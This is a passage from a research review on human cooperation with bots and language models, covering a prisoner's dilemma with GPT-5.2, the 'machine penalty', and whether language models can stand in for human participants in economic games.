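Later experiments tested parts of this setting without the learned planner, and one suggests that the game makes cooperation unusually hard. Kobe University (2025) reports on a study by Danyang Jia, Ivan Romić and colleagues, who recruited more than 2,000 students in China. In a prisoner's dilemma played on a network, 14% cooperated when they had to treat all their neighbours alike, and over 80% did when they could treat each one differently. In the McKee game, a player who wants to stop helping one defector must either cut the link or stop helping everyone. If players could respond to neighbours individually, a planner might have much less to do.

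It also matters whether people know that machines are involved. Shirado and Christakis ran extra groups in which participants knew who the bots were and which offers came from them, and cutting links to defectors still worked. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, found that people were less generous when they knew the network included bots, apparently because they did not think bots deserved help as people do. The results may differ because the earlier study's rules did not let participants withhold help from a bot without also withholding it from their human neighbours.

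*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) fits this explanation. Participants received only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, and their cooperation depended on how the group behaved rather than on whether a partner was labelled as an AI. This result also supports the idea that people conform to those around them.

Bots can also affect behaviour after the game. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025), Harrell and Traeger told some of their 4,171 participants that they were playing with a bot and the rest that they were playing with a human. Those who believed they were playing with a bot cooperated less, both in that game and later with a new human partner. A planner that only recommends links may avoid this problem because it is not a partner, but nobody has tested whether people treat a neighbour differently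 if they know an AI chose that neighbour for them.

Results from one cooperation game can also fail to hold in another. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Rand, 2026) describes 360 versions of a public goods game with 7,100 participants. Letting players punish each other raised the group's welfare by as much as 43% in some versions and lowered it by as much as 44% in others. McKee and colleagues tested their planner with one group size, one set of payoffs and 15 rounds. Doubling the cost of cooperating, for instance, would remove the gain from a link between two cooperators.

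The participants were also strangers, so they lost only future payoffs when they cut a link. Friends and colleagues have other reasons to stay in touch. *Cooperation is not rewarded by friendship*, a study of students' social networks, found that students did not gain friends by cooperating, although generous and selfish students tended to keep apart. Most people might reject a planner's suggestion to drop a friend for being selfish.

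Finally, the learned planner received an exact record of who had cooperated in every round. An online platform would have to infer this from complaints, ratings or the text of messages, and its mistakes would push some cooperators to the edge of the network. The bots of Shirado and Christakis needed only local information, but that information was equally accurate. Researchers could easily test how much accuracy matters by giving the encouragement rule false reports about, say, one choice in ten.

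## Language models as partners and as stand-ins for participants

Most of the agents in these experiments learned one game through long practice and could communicate only through their moves. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has instead learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which surely includes a good deal about the prisoner's dilemma. It can play a game from a one-paragraph description, with no training on that game, and it can talk to the other player. It can therefore serve as a partner for participants, and some researchers hope it can also stand in for participants.

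### A prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) recruited 234 people at two British university laboratories to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Of these, 180 played with the language model GPT-5.2 and were told so in the instructions. The other 54 played with each other.

If both players cooperate in a round, each gets 30 points, and if both defect, each gets 17. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the other player gets nothing. After every round there is an 80% chance of another. Participants played seven matches, each with a new partner or a reset copy of the model. They were paid for one match, at 8 pence a point.

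Because a match will probably continue, defecting doesn't necessarily earn a player more points. If the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, a player who always cooperates earns 30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150 points on average, while one who always defects earns 37 + 0.8 × 17 / (1 − 0.8) = 105. If the partner always cooperates, a player who always defects earns 185. The best choice depends on what the partner will do, which the players can discuss if they can talk.

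| Partner | Chat | Participants | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each match | 72 | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 84.7% |
| Another participant | Before every round | 54 | 76.3% |

Talking once before the match raised cooperation with GPT-5.2 almost as much as talking before every round. In an earlier study of human pairs with the same nominal payoffs, chatting before every round raised cooperation by about 11 points over chatting once. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people need the extra conversations to restore cooperation after a defection, and there was little to restore with GPT-5.2, which nearly always opened by cooperating. When cooperation did break down, the person had defected first in at least 81% of cases.

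Without chat, an estimated 40% of participants followed a strategy of always defecting. GPT-5.2 mostly copied the participant's last move, so this strategy earned about 105 points a match, when cooperating would have earned 150. These participants may have thought they were exploiting a harmless machine.

Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2018 study by Crandall and colleagues in which pre-programmed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines. An agent trained by RL might therefore gain much of the benefit of communicating from a few stock phrases, as long as it does what it says.

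The researchers ran the two chat conditions with GPT-5.2 in Lancaster and the other two conditions in Birmingham because they had run out of participants in Lancaster. This weakens the comparisons. Differences between the two groups of British students are unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but they could easily explain the 8-point gap between human and AI partners. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round but only 40 seconds to chat with each other.

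### Did people treat the AI differently from a person?

The 8-point difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three matches. Participants' strategies seemed to differ more. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which mixture of six simple strategies best fitted the choices in each condition. When people chatted with another person before every round, about 40% appeared to play tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the partner's last move) and 15% appeared to cooperate unconditionally. With GPT-5.2, the estimates were 0% for tit-for-tat and 40% for unconditional cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with a human but cooperate unconditionally with the AI.

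The evidence for unconditional cooperation is thin. The increase from 15% to 40% was not quite significant (p = 0.062) and appeared only when people chatted with the AI before every round. When they chatted once per match, the estimate was 14%, and the most common strategy (56%) was to cooperate until the first defection and then always defect.

These strategies are also hard to tell apart in this experiment because they differ only after somebody has defected. When people played with the AI and had chat before every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection. Someone who would have retaliated but never had a reason to looks the same as someone who would have forgiven everything. Researchers could make the AI occasionally defect at random to see who retaliates.

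Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only half the time. The result about threats seems to describe the chatbot more than the people. It is based on 108 threats in the condition with chat before every round, all made to partners who then defected. People made only about 14 threats in that condition (1.6% of the 849 chat contributions the researchers coded), so GPT-5.2 must have made at least 94 of the 108.

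### Telling people that a player is an AI

According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), researchers have repeatedly found that people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial, an effect called the "machine penalty". In a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues, cited by Anwar and Georgalos, people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, yet they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Harrell and Traeger's participants also cooperated less when they believed they were playing with a bot.

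Anwar and Georgalos argue that conversation removes the penalty. Their results fit this, since people who could chat cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a person. But no human pairs played without chat, so the experiment can't show that people cooperate less with the AI than with a person when they can't chat.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* tested the effect of labelling a player as human or AI. Groups of three people and one programmed player played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player received 100 tokens a round and could contribute them to a shared fund, which the software multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. They programmed it to contribute everything, to match the group's previous average, or to contribute nothing. Participants saw only the group's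 total contribution.

The label made no detectable difference to how much the 236 participants contributed. Under both labels, contributions started at about 40–50 tokens and fell to about 30–40. The estimated difference was 0.4 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.75 to 2.95, and the researchers concluded that any effect was smaller than 5 tokens. Participants then made a single choice in a prisoner's dilemma, supposedly with someone from their group but really with a simulated partner that always cooperated. The label had no significant effect on that choice either. In the debriefing, 44 people said they had doubted what they were told about their group, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

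The 5-token limit is less certain than it looks. The researchers added this test after registering their plans, and it treats participants as independent even though they played in only about 80 groups. If contributions within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the interval would be about 1.4 times as wide, and one end would be just past 5 tokens.

A more basic problem is that contributions were also much the same whether the programmed player gave everything or nothing. If people hardly react to a player's behavior, they have little reason to react to its label. The researchers make a similar point and expect the label might matter more if participants could see what the AI contributed. They contrast their result with a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues, in which participants believed all their partners were machines. The penalty did appear in that study, and only rewards and punishments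 together removed it.

Researchers testing RL agents told participants different things. McDonald and Gonzalez showed people a simulated waiting room before they cooked with an agent, and Koster and colleagues did not say whether a referee was a person or a program. Attig and colleagues told students which of their Hanabi partners were human before asking for ratings. If everyone in a study received the same information, a machine penalty can't easily explain why one agent did better than another. But it could distort comparisons between human and artificial partners, or between studies whose participants received different information.

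Labeling the partner as a person or an agent should matter most in social dilemmas, where a participant can gain at the agent's expense. Participants who share a score with the agent, as in Overcooked, lower their own score by cooperating less. Researchers could measure the label's effect by rerunning the Coins experiments with the same agents and telling half the participants that they are playing with a person.

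A language model can also mediate between people, as the Habermas Machine does. A new experiment using the Democratic AI game could have some groups discuss the two referees through such a mediator before voting, while others chat directly. Comparing the groups would show whether the mediator adds anything to conversation alone.

### Can a language model take the participant's place?

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so a program that could answer for them would be useful. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026) reports that GPT-4 predicted the effects in 70 American survey experiments about as accurately as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, put the correlation between predicted and actual effects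 at 0.85. However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Participants in such surveys also don't respond to one another over many rounds, as players in a repeated game do.

Language models stand in for people less well in games. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared eight of them with people in five classic games, including the public goods game. One measure pairs a random answer from the model with a random answer from a person, and the model wins if its answer is the more common one among people. Several models won more often than people's own answers would have. But a model that always gives the most common human answer can never lose, even if most people answer differently.

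Saxena and colleagues also compared the distribution of each model's answers with the distribution of human answers. The models' answers were bunched too closely together, and the figures imply that every language model matched the human distribution less well than random answers did, by about 8 to 18 points on a scale where 100 is the full range of possible answers.

This would be a serious fault in the games that researchers have used to train mechanism designers. A common pool may collapse because one player in four takes everything. Four copies of a typical player might sustain the pool indefinitely, and a designer that trained with them would never learn to deal with free riders.

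Saxena and colleagues were mainly interested in decision models, a new type of program that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. In nearly every comparison, the four leading ones came closer than the language models to the spread of human answers. But the best of them beat random answers by only 2.4 points, and one, Jev, did worse than random.

Part of the trouble may come from the extra training that companies use to turn language models into helpful assistants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on records of 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. The models predicted people's responses less well after this training than before it. The average loss was small (0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations, depending on the type of training), but in the Qwen family of models it grew from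 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Giving the models details about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, barely changed how well they predicted that person's responses.

Language models can also be too good at a game to represent the people who play it. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), language models played rock-paper-scissors against the same 15 simple programs that 411 people had faced. Each program had a pattern that an attentive opponent could exploit, and the strongest models won more often than people did. The researchers then searched for short computer programs that reproduced each player's choices. The program that best reproduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices tracked the opponent more elaborately than the one that best reproduced people's choices.

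### Adding some human data

A small game shows that language models can be poor stand-ins for participants, and that they do better when researchers adjust them with data from people. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus, so someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) found that nearly all the advanced methods they tried failed to reproduce the spread of people's requests.

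In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason to different depths, and chose the mixture of copies that best matched the requests fewer than 200 people made in one game. They then picked 1,500 games at random from 883,320 new ones inspired by the original, and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that plain GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times the probability from the standard game-theoretic solution. The new games had widely varying rules and included both cooperative and zero-sum games, so the adjustment improved predictions well beyond the original game.

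*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests what a language model needs to be told about people to simulate them. The researchers had one model read records of earlier games and score each player on various traits, such as how sharply the player cut contributions after others had free-ridden. Another model then played new versions of the game with these scores in its instructions. For each type of game, the researchers chose the single trait that most improved the match with people in the earlier games. They compared it with a longer list of traits and with ready-made descriptions of people that had nothing to do with the games.

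In the table, 0 means the simulated results matched people's results no better than an uninformed guess would, and 100 means they matched about as well as results from another group of people.

| Game | No description | Best ready-made description | One chosen trait | All traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 18.6 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Three-player bargaining | 40.5 | 50.8 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
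| Variants of the 11–20 game | 12.2 | 37.1 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

A single well-chosen trait did at least as well as the full list. But a trait chosen for one type of game could worsen the simulation of another. The score fell to −68.0 when the researchers used the trait from the 11–20 game to simulate the public goods game.

The high score for the 11–20 variants compares the overall mix of requests across many variants with the same kind of bonus. The chosen trait helped the model produce about the right mix overall, but when Na and colleagues checked the predictions for each variant separately, the model with no description did better. A researcher choosing between two tax schedules, or two ways of sharing a fund, needs to know how people will respond to each one.

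### Language models and imitation models

An imitation model fitted to one game has the opposite strengths. The network that Koster and colleagues used in the Democratic AI study predicts only how people contribute in that game and would be useless for bargaining. But it learned from thousands of recorded games and gives a probability for every possible contribution, so it represents the variation in what people contribute, not just the typical choice.

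An imitation model is also cheap enough to train with. The Democratic AI designer trained on about 5 million simulated games played under its own rule, or about 200 million decisions. Saxena and colleagues estimate that half a million decisions would cost $400 to $600 with the more expensive language models they tested, and take one to four days with ten requests running at a time. At that rate, the designer's training would cost at least $160,000 and take more than a year. The cheapest of the leading decision models would cut the cost to about $1,200 to $3,600, but the training would still take months. For now, language models are better suited to checking a few finished rules than to training a designer.

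Fine-tuning might combine some of the strengths of both. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model that some of them had earlier fine-tuned on people's choices in many experiments. Even on tasks it had not been trained on, it predicted people's behaviour better than its starting model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

The Democratic AI votes would make a good test of all these approaches. The original simulated players did not reproduce how much the learned rule's vote share against the liberal egalitarian rule varied with inequality. Researchers could describe both rules to three language models, one unmodified, one given a chosen trait and one fine-tuned like Centaur, and see whether any of them predicts at which levels of inequality the learned rule would lose. They would have to use models trained before the results came out, or change the endowments and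 recruit new voters, because a model trained on the article might recall the results.
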